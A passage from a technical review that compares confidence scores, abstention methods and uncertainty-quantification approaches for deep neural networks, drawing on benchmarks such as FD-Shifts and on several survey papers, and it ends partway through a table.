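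Xia and Bouganis found such crossovers when they varied either the share of OOD inputs in their tests or the penalty for answering on an OOD input relative to misclassifying a familiar one. Energy and ViM beat MSP when far OOD images were common, but did worse than MSP on near OOD images at every share tested.

Franc and colleagues point out that OOD inputs make up an unrealistically large share of the OpenOOD data, more than half in some cases. This probably explains an unexpected result in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Far OOD images should be easier to detect than near ones, but the CIFAR-100 network had a DS-F1 of 67% with near images and only 57% with far ones. MSP's AUROC was almost the same for both, at 0.81 and 0.79. If the far sets contain more images, the detector wrongly accepts more of them and precision falls.

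Franc and colleagues avoid choosing a share by setting separate limits for ID and OOD inputs. The average they use in *SCOD* does not depend on the number of OOD images either, but it still involves a judgement about their importance, because it weights one percentage point of error on accepted ID inputs the same as one percentage point of accepted OOD inputs. An engineer who knows roughly how common OOD inputs will be can instead measure the acceptance rates for right answers, mistakes and OOD inputs separately, and combine them as in the table above.

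## Which confidence scores catch the most mistakes?

No confidence score catches the most mistakes in every situation, but the simplest one, maximum softmax probability (MSP), has been hard to beat. Some of the evidence comes from FD-Shifts, an experiment in which Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from separate fields on the same task, catching a classifier's mistakes.

"A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification" argued that four fields had much the same purpose but didn't compare their methods with each other. Research on misclassification detection tested whether scores separated right answers from wrong ones, usually on data similar to the training data. UQ research used measures such as log loss, which can only evaluate scores that are probabilities. OOD research tested only on new classes. It called some of these "near" but ignored inputs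 even closer to the training data, such as a known class in bad weather. Abstention research had a suitable task and a suitable measure, AURC, but rarely tested under distribution shift.

Three methods show how little the fields had compared. All three train a network to output its own confidence, and nobody had tested them against each other:

- ConfidNet adds a second network that predicts how much probability the classifier gives to the true class.
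- Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" output to the classifier and gives partial credit during training for any probability placed on it.
- DeVries and Taylor's method mixes some of the true label into the prediction when the network's confidence output is low, and penalises low confidence.

### The FD-Shifts experiment

Jaeger and colleagues used six collections of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), tissue images (Camelyon17), wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam) and ImageNet photographs sorted into broad groups (BREEDS). They then tested the classifiers on several kinds of shift:

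- Sub-class shift introduces new varieties of known classes. For example, a network learned to sort CIFAR-100 images into broad groups, with one class from each group left out of training. Tissue from a new hospital also went into this category.
- Corruption adds noise, blur and similar damage, with 15 types at five levels of severity.
- New classes came either from similar collections, such as CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 network, or from very different ones, such as house numbers.

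Besides the three trained methods, the comparison included MSP, entropy, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis score and several scores computed from 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The classifiers were fairly small convolutional networks (CNNs) and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives AURC × 1000 (lower is better) for the ViT with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
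|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Sub-class shift | 70 | 86 | 158 |
| Corruption | 69 | 79 | 83 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Figures can be compared only within a row. The last two rows are high partly because many of the images have no right answer. If half of the test images come from new classes, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 153 on this scale.

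MSP did best wherever the correct class was one the network had been trained on. Under sub-class shift, the Mahalanobis score had more than twice MSP's AURC, presumably because it assigned low confidence to new varieties even when the network classified them correctly.

Jaeger and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for MSP's advantage under covariate shift than for any rule about which new classes suit OOD scores. They conclude that OOD scores lead on very different new classes and that, with one exception, this lead disappears on similar ones. But in their table, the Mahalanobis score beat MSP on CIFAR-10 images, which they count as similar, and lost to it on house numbers, which they count as different.

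The three trained methods were less consistent than MSP. These figures are AURC × 1000 for the CNNs. For the wildlife photographs, the shift is to new camera locations.

| Score | CIFAR-100, familiar | Wildlife, familiar | Wildlife, shifted | Tissue, familiar | Tissue, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70 | 62 | 70 | 10.1 | 143 |
| MSP averaged over dropout runs | 67 | 53 | 66 | 6.9 | 151 |
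| ConfidNet | 73 | 143 | 144 | 5.0 | 132 |
| Deep Gamblers | 90 | 101 | 89 | 4.1 | 218 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 91 | 96 | 100 | 33.8 | 282 |

ConfidNet beat MSP on tissue from both the old hospitals and the new one, but its AURC on wildlife was more than twice MSP's. Deep Gamblers was the best of the five on tissue from the old hospitals but much worse than MSP on tissue from the new one. Results on the tissue images varied a lot between training runs. No published method beat MSP across the whole range of tests, but an engineer with one data set and plenty of labels might still find a better score for that data set.

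The comparison also resolved conflicting results from two measures. ConfidNet ranked right answers above wrong ones better than averaged dropout did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its inventors had reported. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. AURC, for which lower is better, reflects both ranking and accuracy, and dropout scored better on both data sets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10 (5.2 versus 5.3).

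### Kinds of uncertainty and a rounding error

If expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, expected entropy should be better at finding mistakes on familiar images, and mutual information should be better at catching new classes. With Monte Carlo dropout on the CNNs, the first prediction held, but the second held for only one of the three sets of new classes. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, expected entropy had an AURC of 72.5 and mutual information had 76.9 (lower is better). Expected entropy was also better on unfamiliar animals, with 175 against 218, and the two tied at 313 on new classes from CIFAR-10. Mutual information was better on house numbers, with 535 against 544.

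Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are empirically indistinguishable. Their result is a good reason not to choose a dropout score by the kind of uncertainty it is supposed to measure. But dropout is only one approximation to Bayesian inference, so the test does not rule out that another method could separate the two.

Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic also makes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) a worse confidence score. Suppose a two-class network gives one picture logits 20 apart and another logits 30 apart. The top probabilities are about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻¹³. The usual 32-bit format rounds both to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank the two pictures.

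This rounding affects accurate networks most because they produce so many extreme probabilities. It affected 82% of CIFAR-10 images for the ViT. Switching to 64 bits cut MSP's AURC from 3.5 to 0.95 and raised its AUROC for detecting mistakes from 0.86 to 0.95. The switch made almost no difference for the CNN. Temperature scaling before the softmax also reduces the problem. Papers reporting that a new score beats MSP on a highly accurate network should therefore state how they computed MSP.

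### Eighteen abstention methods on 44 data sets

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, asked the narrower question of which abstention method works best, but used far more data. They compared 18 methods on 20 image data sets and 24 tables of data from areas such as finance and healthcare. Each method had to answer between 70% and 99% of inputs. To make easy and hard tasks comparable, they divided each error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

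The table gives the average relative error on tasks with more than two classes, for the two best and two worst methods.

| Method | Answering 99% | Answering 70% |
|---|---|---|
| MSP averaged over an ensemble | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| MSP of one network | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG | 0.256 | 0.256 |

SELE and REG train the classifier on half of the training data and use the other half to learn where it makes mistakes. The classifier therefore has less data to learn from, which probably explains some of their higher error at 99% coverage. The smaller training set does not explain why REG's error failed to fall when it could refuse 30% of inputs.

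The ensemble always ranked first, although many other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. Its relative error was about 8% lower than that of a single network, but it requires training ten networks. SelectiveNet, which trains a selector together with the classifier, did significantly worse than the leading methods in at least some comparisons.

Pugnana and colleagues then gave the image classifiers images of random pixels, which a good selector should refuse. No method refused all of them on every data set. Averaged over data sets and coverage targets, the ensemble that ranked best for catching mistakes accepted 35% of the noise. The same kind of ensemble accepted only 22% when it used entropy as its score, but it was worse at catching mistakes. On one set of microscope images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise, while REG, one of the worst methods for catching mistakes,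 refused all of it.

Random pixels are an extreme test, and a simple filter could remove them before they reach the classifier. Still, the results show that a selector that works well on familiar images may not reject even obvious nonsense.

The average error rate also doesn't show which inputs a system refuses. On seven two-class data sets where one class was rare, most methods refused the rare class disproportionately often. When answering 70% of inputs, 11 of the 18 methods left the rare class with less than half its original share among the answered inputs. If 10% of patients had a disease, for example, fewer than 5% of the patients who received an answer would have it. Two methods designed to preserve the ranking of the two classes avoided this problem.

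A weak score can also cause the error to exceed a guaranteed rate. Pugnana and colleagues applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search with a strict target of one tenth of the error from always predicting the most common class. REG's actual error averaged almost three times the target. REG ranked predictions so poorly that, in many of the data sets, probably no threshold could have met the target.

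### When the answer is a number

Regression models predict a number, so they have no maximum softmax probability (MSP). In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested ten methods on 12 image data sets, for tasks such as counting cells or estimating the volume of a heart chamber. Each method gave an interval for the answer. The researchers adjusted the intervals on validation images so that 90% contained the true number, then measured this share, called interval coverage, on the test images.

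When the training and test data came from the same distribution, every method's prediction intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. This coverage fell sharply when the test data shifted. When models trained on images of 50 to 150 cells were tested on images of 1 to 200, even an ensemble's intervals contained the true count only 59% of the time. On tissue images from another institution, most methods reached only 55% to 70% coverage. Conformal prediction also failed, because its guarantee does not apply to shifted data.

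Gustafsson and colleagues then used an OOD score to decide when the network should abstain. It abstained when an image's features had a low density under a model of the training features. They set the threshold so that 95% of validation images would pass. The results below are for a single network, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Test | Interval coverage, all images | Share answered | Interval coverage, answered | Interval coverage, refused |
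|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts | 54% | 54% | 89% | 13% |
| Heart volumes | 73% | 71% | 75% | 68% |

On the cell images, the score filtered out almost exactly the images whose intervals were wrong. On the heart images, it filtered out 29%, but most of those had correct intervals, and the share of wrong intervals among the remaining images was almost as large as before. The heart network had trained on images taken at the end of a contraction, when the chamber is small, but the test images showed it full. Nearly all the test images were therefore unfamiliar in a similar way, which may be why unfamiliarity predicted so poorly which intervals would be wrong.

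The density score generally improved interval coverage more than the model's own predicted variance did, so the advantage of maximum softmax probability (MSP) in classification does not carry over to variance in regression. But the methods that improved coverage most also rejected more images, so a fair ranking would compare methods at the same rejection rate.

### Newer scores and pretrained networks

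OOD researchers have proposed many scores since FD-Shifts. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on CNNs trained from scratch and on ViTs fine-tuned after pretraining. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by distance in CLIP's feature space, and looked for groups of top scores whose differences were not statistically significant.

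| Kind of failure | Leading scores, CNN | Leading scores, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on familiar images | MSP, GEN, trained confidence outputs | MSP, GEN |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No clear leader |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual and ViM, among others |

GEN is a form of entropy. CTM compares an input's features with the average features of a class, fDBD measures how far the input's features are from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide adjusts the logits using nearby training examples. Kernel PCA error, like the residual score, measures how far the features lie outside the main patterns in the training data.

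The first row matches FD-Shifts for both kinds of network. The other rows suggest that the best OOD score depends on the network and on how different the new classes are, so "use an OOD score for new classes" is too vague to be useful advice.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use how tightly a network clusters each class's features to predict which scores would work. They learned the prediction on one type of CNN and applied it to another, which gave a shortlist of about eight scores for each network. On far OOD images, the best score on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22 scores by 0.50 on average, compared with 2.57 for the strongest single score used everywhere.

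Much of that gain comes from picking the best of eight scores after seeing the results. Random shortlists of the same length had a shortfall of 1.43. A user without OOD data would not know which score on the list to pick. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones, so the method does not yet help with large pretrained models.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested pretrained ImageNet networks on 77 covariate shifts each: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, a set of difficult natural photographs, and a set of art and other renditions. Every image belonged to a class the network was trained on. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

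| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| KNN | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the ViT, the Mahalanobis score was worse than chance at finding mistakes. The early conclusion that MSP is the best single score for finding mistakes on known classes therefore holds for these networks. But with a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, fDBD did slightly better than MSP (AUROC 0.801 compared with 0.792).

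*ViLU* (2025) reports a similar pattern for CLIP. Across 13 data sets, a softmax score was a strong baseline and beat more complex methods. But it was least useful on satellite images, where CLIP was right only 36% of the time and the score's AUROC for finding mistakes was 0.64.

### Improving on MSP

CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, improves on MSP by adding information from the features. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the MSP into percentiles and combines them:

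S = w · ln(s_MSP) + (1 − w) · ln(s_residual)

Here s_MSP is the share of correctly classified validation images with an MSP no higher than the new image's, and s_residual is the share that are further from their neighbours than the new image is from its own. With w = 0.9, an image with s_MSP = 0.8 and s_residual = 0.01 gets S = −0.66. An image with an ordinary s_residual of 0.5 would get the same S with an s_MSP of 0.52. A very unusual residual can therefore move an image far down the ranking, even though MSP has most of the weight.

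Removing the main directions matters because they largely determine the class, and MSP already reflects them. Measuring distance within the predicted class instead of over all classes raised the residual score's own AUROC by 5.6 percentage points on the ViT, but the gain shrank to about 0.2 points when the score was combined with MSP.

CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests across five networks and lost by tiny margins in the other three. This contradicts the strongest reading of FD-Shifts, that nothing reliably improves on MSP, but the average gains were small, from 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points of AUROC in the table.

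The gains were larger where MSP was weaker. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in their fine-tuning, and CANARY gained 0.42 points on the one with the weaker MSP and 0.08 on the other. They conclude that the quality of MSP drives the gain. But fine-tuning also changes the features, so although architecture can't explain the difference, MSP may not be the cause either.

Another approach checks whether the prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each image, including a slight rotation, added noise and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little its confidence changes. On four data sets with pretrained CNNs, the score had an average AUROC of 0.819 for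 finding mistakes, compared with 0.876 for MSP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

They explain this by proving that a change can alter the predicted class only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where γ is the difference between the top two logits and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change in the logits. Suppose γ = 5 and the change lowers the top logit by 2 and raises the next by 2. Then √2 · ‖Δ‖ = 4, so the prediction stays the same. An unstable prediction therefore tends to be one with a small γ, which the original output already reveals. Stability adds information only if wrong answers move more than right ones with the same γ, and in their tests on unaltered images they hardly did.

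Attacks are an exception, because an attacker can deliberately make a wrong answer look confident. When Kalita and Singh let the attack change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, the consistency score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP's AUROC was 0.37, so it usually gave attacked images higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but then changes the model's answer less often. Consistency also beat the logit difference γ on noisy images, but not on other kinds of shift.

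### Matching the score to the failure

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a sensible default when most failures will be mistakes on known classes, including corrupted pictures and new varieties of those classes. A score based on the network's features can be more useful for new classes, where the network may be confident and wrong.

An engineer who does not know which kinds of input to expect should also consider how much worse each choice could make the results. For the ViT trained on CIFAR-100, switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score lowered AURC × 1000 by 19 on new classes from CIFAR-10 but raised it by 88 under sub-class shift. These figures come from different tests and cannot simply be added, but they are a reason to add a feature score to MSP rather than replace MSP. Shin and Kim's results support this for covariate shift, and Li and colleagues' double-scoring results support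 it for far OOD images. The evidence is weaker for near OOD images.

Some mistakes will escape all of these scores. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident mistake on a picture whose features are typical of the wrong class. A better classifier may get such a picture right. In FD-Shifts, moving from the CNN to the pretrained ViT cut MSP's AURC on familiar CIFAR-100 images from 70 to 14, far more than any change of score did. But pretraining does not always help. On familiar wildlife photographs, the ViT was less accurate than the CNN, and MSP's AURC rose from 62 to 86.

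## What do reviews of uncertainty quantification cover that reviews of abstention do not?

Several of the confidence scores in the previous section came from dropout and ensembles. Reviews of uncertainty quantification (UQ) explain how such methods estimate uncertainty, why some do it better than others, and what the estimates can be used for besides abstention. Reviews of abstention mostly take a score as given and explain how to use it to decide whether to answer.

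### What the abstention reviews contain

Hasan and colleagues chose their papers through a formal search on 30 January 2023, using a database that includes preprints. A title had to contain a term such as "selective prediction", "reject option" or "abstention", and the abstract had to mention deep learning or networks. They also searched for titles with phrases such as "I don't know". From the results, they kept the 76 papers in which a neural network makes the predictions and some mechanism rejects or selects among them.

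A paper that estimates uncertainty without rejecting anything fails at both steps. The search would not have returned *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which introduced Monte Carlo dropout, because its title contains none of the search terms. Dropout still appears in the review, but as a source of rejection scores. Such a search also misses work on rejection that uses other terms, such as "failure detection".

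The narrow scope was probably deliberate. Three of the eight authors, Moloud Abdar, Abbas Khosravi and Saeid Nahavandi, had already co-written a large review of UQ in 2021.

Hasan and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. Post-training methods, which most of the papers use, add a rejection rule to a classifier that has already been trained. End-to-end methods build rejection into the training, either through an extra "reject" class or a loss function that covers both prediction and rejection.

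Hendrickx and colleagues include all kinds of machine learning models. They organise their survey around seven questions: when a model should abstain, how to build one that can, how to train it, which kinds of rejection standard models allow, how to evaluate the result, which applications need it, and how the field relates to others. They distinguish three architectures:

- A separated rejector is a filter in front of the predictor, like the novelty filter discussed earlier.
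- A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output, as a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. Engineers can add one to an existing model, but it is only as good as its confidence score.
- An integrated rejector is part of the same model as the predictor. Training can adapt each part to the other, but this may require a new learning algorithm.

Ruggieri and Pugnana organise their survey by what a system does when its output is uncertain. It can refuse, pass the input to another model, pass it to a person, or report the uncertainty to the user. Uncertainty quantification is the last of these.

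### How the UQ reviews are organised

*A Review of Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* (Abdar and colleagues, 2021) covers techniques, applications and open challenges. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) calls it extensive. Gillis and Trappenberg note the review's very large bibliography but find its comparison of the methods' strengths and weaknesses limited.

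Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, concentrate on what uncertainty is and how to represent it. A single probability can be the same for knowledge and ignorance. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a probability of one half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore compare probability distributions with sets of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, where a larger set means greater ignorance.

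They also argue that the border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate completely once a second is added. For instance, the blurred animal is irreducibly ambiguous to a system that has only the photograph, but a recording of a bark would resolve the ambiguity.

*A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2023) identifies five causes of uncertainty in the steps from collecting data to making a prediction: variation in the real world, measurement error, the network's design, its training, and inputs that do not belong to the task. It groups methods for quantifying uncertainty into single networks, Bayesian networks, ensembles and test-time augmentation, which compares a network's predictions on several altered copies of an input.

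He, Jiang and colleagues argue in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (2023; published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026) that sorting methods by architecture does not help a user choose one. They instead sort methods by whether each captures uncertainty from the data, the model, or both. Gillis and Trappenberg, by contrast, separate the methods that produce a set of predictions from the measures that summarise the set, because most of these methods work with most of the measures.

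These reviews define "model uncertainty" differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it to mean uncertainty about whether the right kind of model is in use, while He and colleagues use it for all epistemic uncertainty, including uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. Gawlikowski and colleagues also count unfamiliar inputs as a cause of uncertainty, such as a bird shown to a network that classifies cats and dogs. Including such inputs makes OOD detection part of UQ, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that uncertainty becomes difficult or even impossible to assess if new classes can appear.

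### Approximating the posterior over weights

Large Bayesian networks have to approximate the posterior, which is the probability distribution over weights given the training data. He et al. compare several ways to do this.

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. A large H means the data determine the weights precisely.

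The earlier one-dimensional classifier had p(dog | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) with the slope θ = 1 found by training. If H = 4, the slope has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5. The last column shows the prediction averaged over plausible slopes.

| Input | Probability of "dog", trained slope only | Probability of "dog", averaged over slopes |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3, at the edge of the training data | 0.95 | 0.90 |
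| x = 20, far outside it | 0.999999998 | 0.98 |

About 2% of the plausible slopes are negative and would classify the second input as a cat, so the average cannot exceed 98%. This removes most of the overconfidence. But the unfamiliar input still gets the higher confidence, so any threshold that accepts x = 3 also accepts x = 20.

H⁻¹ becomes too large to compute when a network has many weights, because a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Engineers therefore ignore correlations between weights, treat each layer separately, or apply the method only to the last layer. An advantage of the Laplace approximation is that it works on an already trained network.

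Variational inference acts during training. It chooses a simple distribution q over the weights to maximise

E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards weights that fit the training data D. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior p. In the simplest version, each weight has its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of values to learn and ignores correlations between weights.

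Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through possible weights. In a basic version, it always accepts a proposed step to more probable weights, and it accepts a step to weights that are half as probable 50% of the time. The visited weights eventually follow the exact posterior, but there is no general way to know how many steps are enough.

Monte Carlo dropout is much simpler to use, but its uncertainty estimates depend on the dropout rate, the fraction of units switched off. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this rate also controls how strongly dropout regularizes the network during training. Changing the rate to improve the uncertainty estimates may therefore make the predictions worse.

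### Why full ensembles outperform cheap ones

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so researchers have looked for cheaper ensembles. In BatchEnsemble, each member m multiplies a shared weight matrix W, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors:

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the ensemble members share a million weights and each adds 2,000 values of its own. Snapshot ensembles save one network at several points during a single training run. SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights a network has at different points near the end of training.

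Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the weaknesses of these methods to a lack of diversity. Many regions of weights fit the training data well, separated by weights that fit it poorly. Networks trained from different random starting points tend to end up in different regions and behave differently on new inputs. Snapshots, SWAG, dropout and the common variational approximations usually stay within one region. BatchEnsemble's members make almost identical predictions.

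A formula for predicting numbers shows the effect of similarity. If each of M members has error variance V and each pair has error covariance C, their average has variance

V/M + (1 − 1/M) · C

With five members and V = 1, the variance is 0.2 if their errors are unrelated and 0.96 if C = 0.95, so five nearly identical networks are hardly better than one. MultiSWAG combines SWAG distributions from several independently trained networks and recovers much of the lost performance, which supports this explanation.

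Gillis and Trappenberg summarise the evidence with ratings. "Low" means close to or below the MSP baseline, and "high" means comparable to a deep ensemble. M is the number of networks.

| Method | Training cost | OOD detection | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Small addition to a trained network | Low | Medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 network | Medium | Medium |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 network | Low | Low |
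| Snapshot ensemble | 1 network | Medium | Medium |
| Distance-aware networks (DUQ, DDU, DUE) | 1 network | High | Medium to high |
| Deep ensemble | M networks | High | High |

The deep ensemble is rated "high" because it defines the top of the scale. The other ratings combine studies that used different networks and data, and the rating for snapshot ensembles is partly inferred from how the method works. These ratings are not measurements, but they are a reasonable guide to what to try first.

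Some studies also suggest that the advantage of full ensembles is smaller than it looks. Gillis and Trappenberg cite one that achieved much of the benefit with less computation, and another in which common measures overstated the gains unless the researchers calibrated each method first. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation.

### Distance and evidence in a single network

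Distance-aware networks borrow an idea from Gaussian processes, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. With one noise-free training example at distance d, and similarity defined as e^(−d²/2), the variance of the prediction is

1 − e^(−d²)

This uncertainty is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. The formula does not contain the example's label, so this kind of uncertainty measures how unfamiliar an input is and cannot show that two classes overlap.

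An exact Gaussian process takes eight times as long to fit when the data double, and plain distances between images are not very meaningful. Distance-aware networks therefore measure distances between features, which training keeps apart for different inputs by encouraging

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ < ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ < L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

where h(x) is the feature vector and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. He and colleagues caution that distances between features may still not reflect how similar the inputs really are.

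Evidential networks instead output a positive number αₖ for each class k, which represents the evidence for that class. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the total evidence. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, and this distribution narrows as α₀ grows.

| Picture | Evidence for cat, dog | Predicted probabilities | Standard deviation of the cat probability |
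|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 50, 50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Aeroplane | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.29 |

MSP is 0.5 for both pictures, but the total evidence separates them in a single pass. These are the outputs we would want, but nothing in the basic method ensures that a real network assigns little evidence to an aeroplane, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that such networks are often overconfident on far OOD inputs. Prior networks address this by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, so, like outlier exposure, they depend on which examples are chosen. Posterior networks don't need such examples, because they estimate how common an input's features were in training.

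He and colleagues define data uncertainty in an evidential network inconsistently, as the entropy of the predicted probabilities in one place and as the average entropy over the Dirichlet distribution in another. For the aeroplane, these are 1 bit and 0.72 bits. The usual entropy decomposition treats the first as total uncertainty and the second as data uncertainty.

### Measuring disagreement

Mutual information compares each member of an ensemble with the average prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg also review measures that compare the members in pairs. One is the expected pairwise KL divergence,

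EPKL = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ). Another, EPJS, replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both members with their midpoint and cannot exceed 1 bit.

Suppose one network gives cat and dog equal probability and a second is almost certain of cat.

| Second network's probability of cat | Mutual information | EPKL | EPJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
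| 0.999999 | 0.31 | 2.49 | 0.16 |

The second network's prediction hardly changes, but EPKL triples because KL grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. A single overconfident member can therefore dominate the score. With two networks, EPJS is always half the mutual information, so the two measures rank inputs in the same order, but their rankings can differ in larger ensembles.

Gillis and Trappenberg prefer the stability of EPJS on mathematical grounds but say this does not make it the best OOD detector. Pairwise measures also need more computation as ensembles grow, since doubling the number of members quadruples the number of pairs.

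### Predicting numbers and outlines

For tasks such as counting cells, a network can output a mean f(x) and a variance σ²(x) and train on the loss

(y − f(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ ln σ²(x)

For an error of 2, this loss is 2.0 if the predicted variance is 1, 1.2 if it is 4, and 1.5 if it is 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so it penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution. However, a large σ² also shrinks the gradient that corrects the mean. The network can learn to predict a high variance for a difficult image instead of learning to count its cells.

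An ensemble splits the total variance of a prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. Suppose three networks predict 100, 104 and 108 cells, with variances of 9, 16 and 11. The average of these variances, 12, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the three predictions, 10.7, represents epistemic uncertainty, and the total is 22.7.

Another method trains a network to output the two ends of an interval, using the loss

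average width + λ · max(0, (1 − α) − C)²

where C is the share of intervals that contain the true number and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SelectiveNet's penalty for answering too few inputs has the same form.

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, but separate probabilities for each pixel don't show which pixels belong together. Suppose one radiologist includes a strip of 100 pixels in a tumour and another leaves it out. A network could give each pixel in the strip a probability of 0.5, but drawing the pixels independently would produce a speckled strip that neither radiologist would accept. He et al. describe generative models that draw one random code for the whole image and turn it into a complete outline, so several draws show different plausible outlines. Diffusion models can represent more complicated possibilities than the older variational autoencoders, but may need hundreds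 or thousands of steps per draw.

Reviews of abstention also cover regression. Hendrickx and colleagues define rejection for regression by allowing errors up to a chosen tolerance. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a rule under which a model predicts only when the estimated variance is low enough, and they add that selective regression has received limited attention.

### Choosing what to label next

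Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Total uncertainty is a poor guide for this because it doesn't show whether networks disagree. In the earlier example, two networks both gave the blurred animal even odds but disagreed completely about the cartoon cat, yet the total uncertainty was the same for both pictures.

The cartoon is more useful to label than the blurred animal. Its label would prove one of the networks wrong, while a label for the blurred animal would not reveal which network is better, because both made the same prediction. Mutual information is higher for the cartoon because it measures how much we expect to learn about the model from a label. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that choosing by total entropy leads to labelling inputs that are merely noisy.

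Hüllermeier and Waegeman give both active learning and the reject option as reasons to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The case is stronger for active learning, because Chow's rule for rejecting inputs depends only on the probability of a mistake. With the reject option, the distinction becomes useful only after the model rejects an input, when someone has to decide what to do about it.

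### What the UQ reviews leave out

The UQ reviews give much less space to abstention. Gawlikowski et al. and He et al. both mention passing uncertain cases to human experts as a reason to estimate uncertainty, but the part of He et al.'s review on uses of UQ covers OOD detection, active learning and reinforcement learning.

Gillis and Trappenberg give selective prediction one short subsection. Their table of approaches to OOD detection and abstention has 12 entries for OOD detection and four for abstention, one of which is the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues. They rate UQ methods on OOD detection and calibration but not on selective risk. They also cite Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper as using the entropy decomposition in selective prediction, but that paper used MSP and the variance across dropout runs as its two scores instead.

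They write that the quality of an abstention decision follows directly from the quality of the uncertainty estimate. This leaves out the user's aims, of which Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish three: answering as much as possible while keeping the error rate under a limit, making as few errors as possible at a required coverage, and minimising total cost. We can apply all three to the ten photographs from the first section, choosing the best threshold in hindsight.

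| Aim | Photographs answered | Mistakes |
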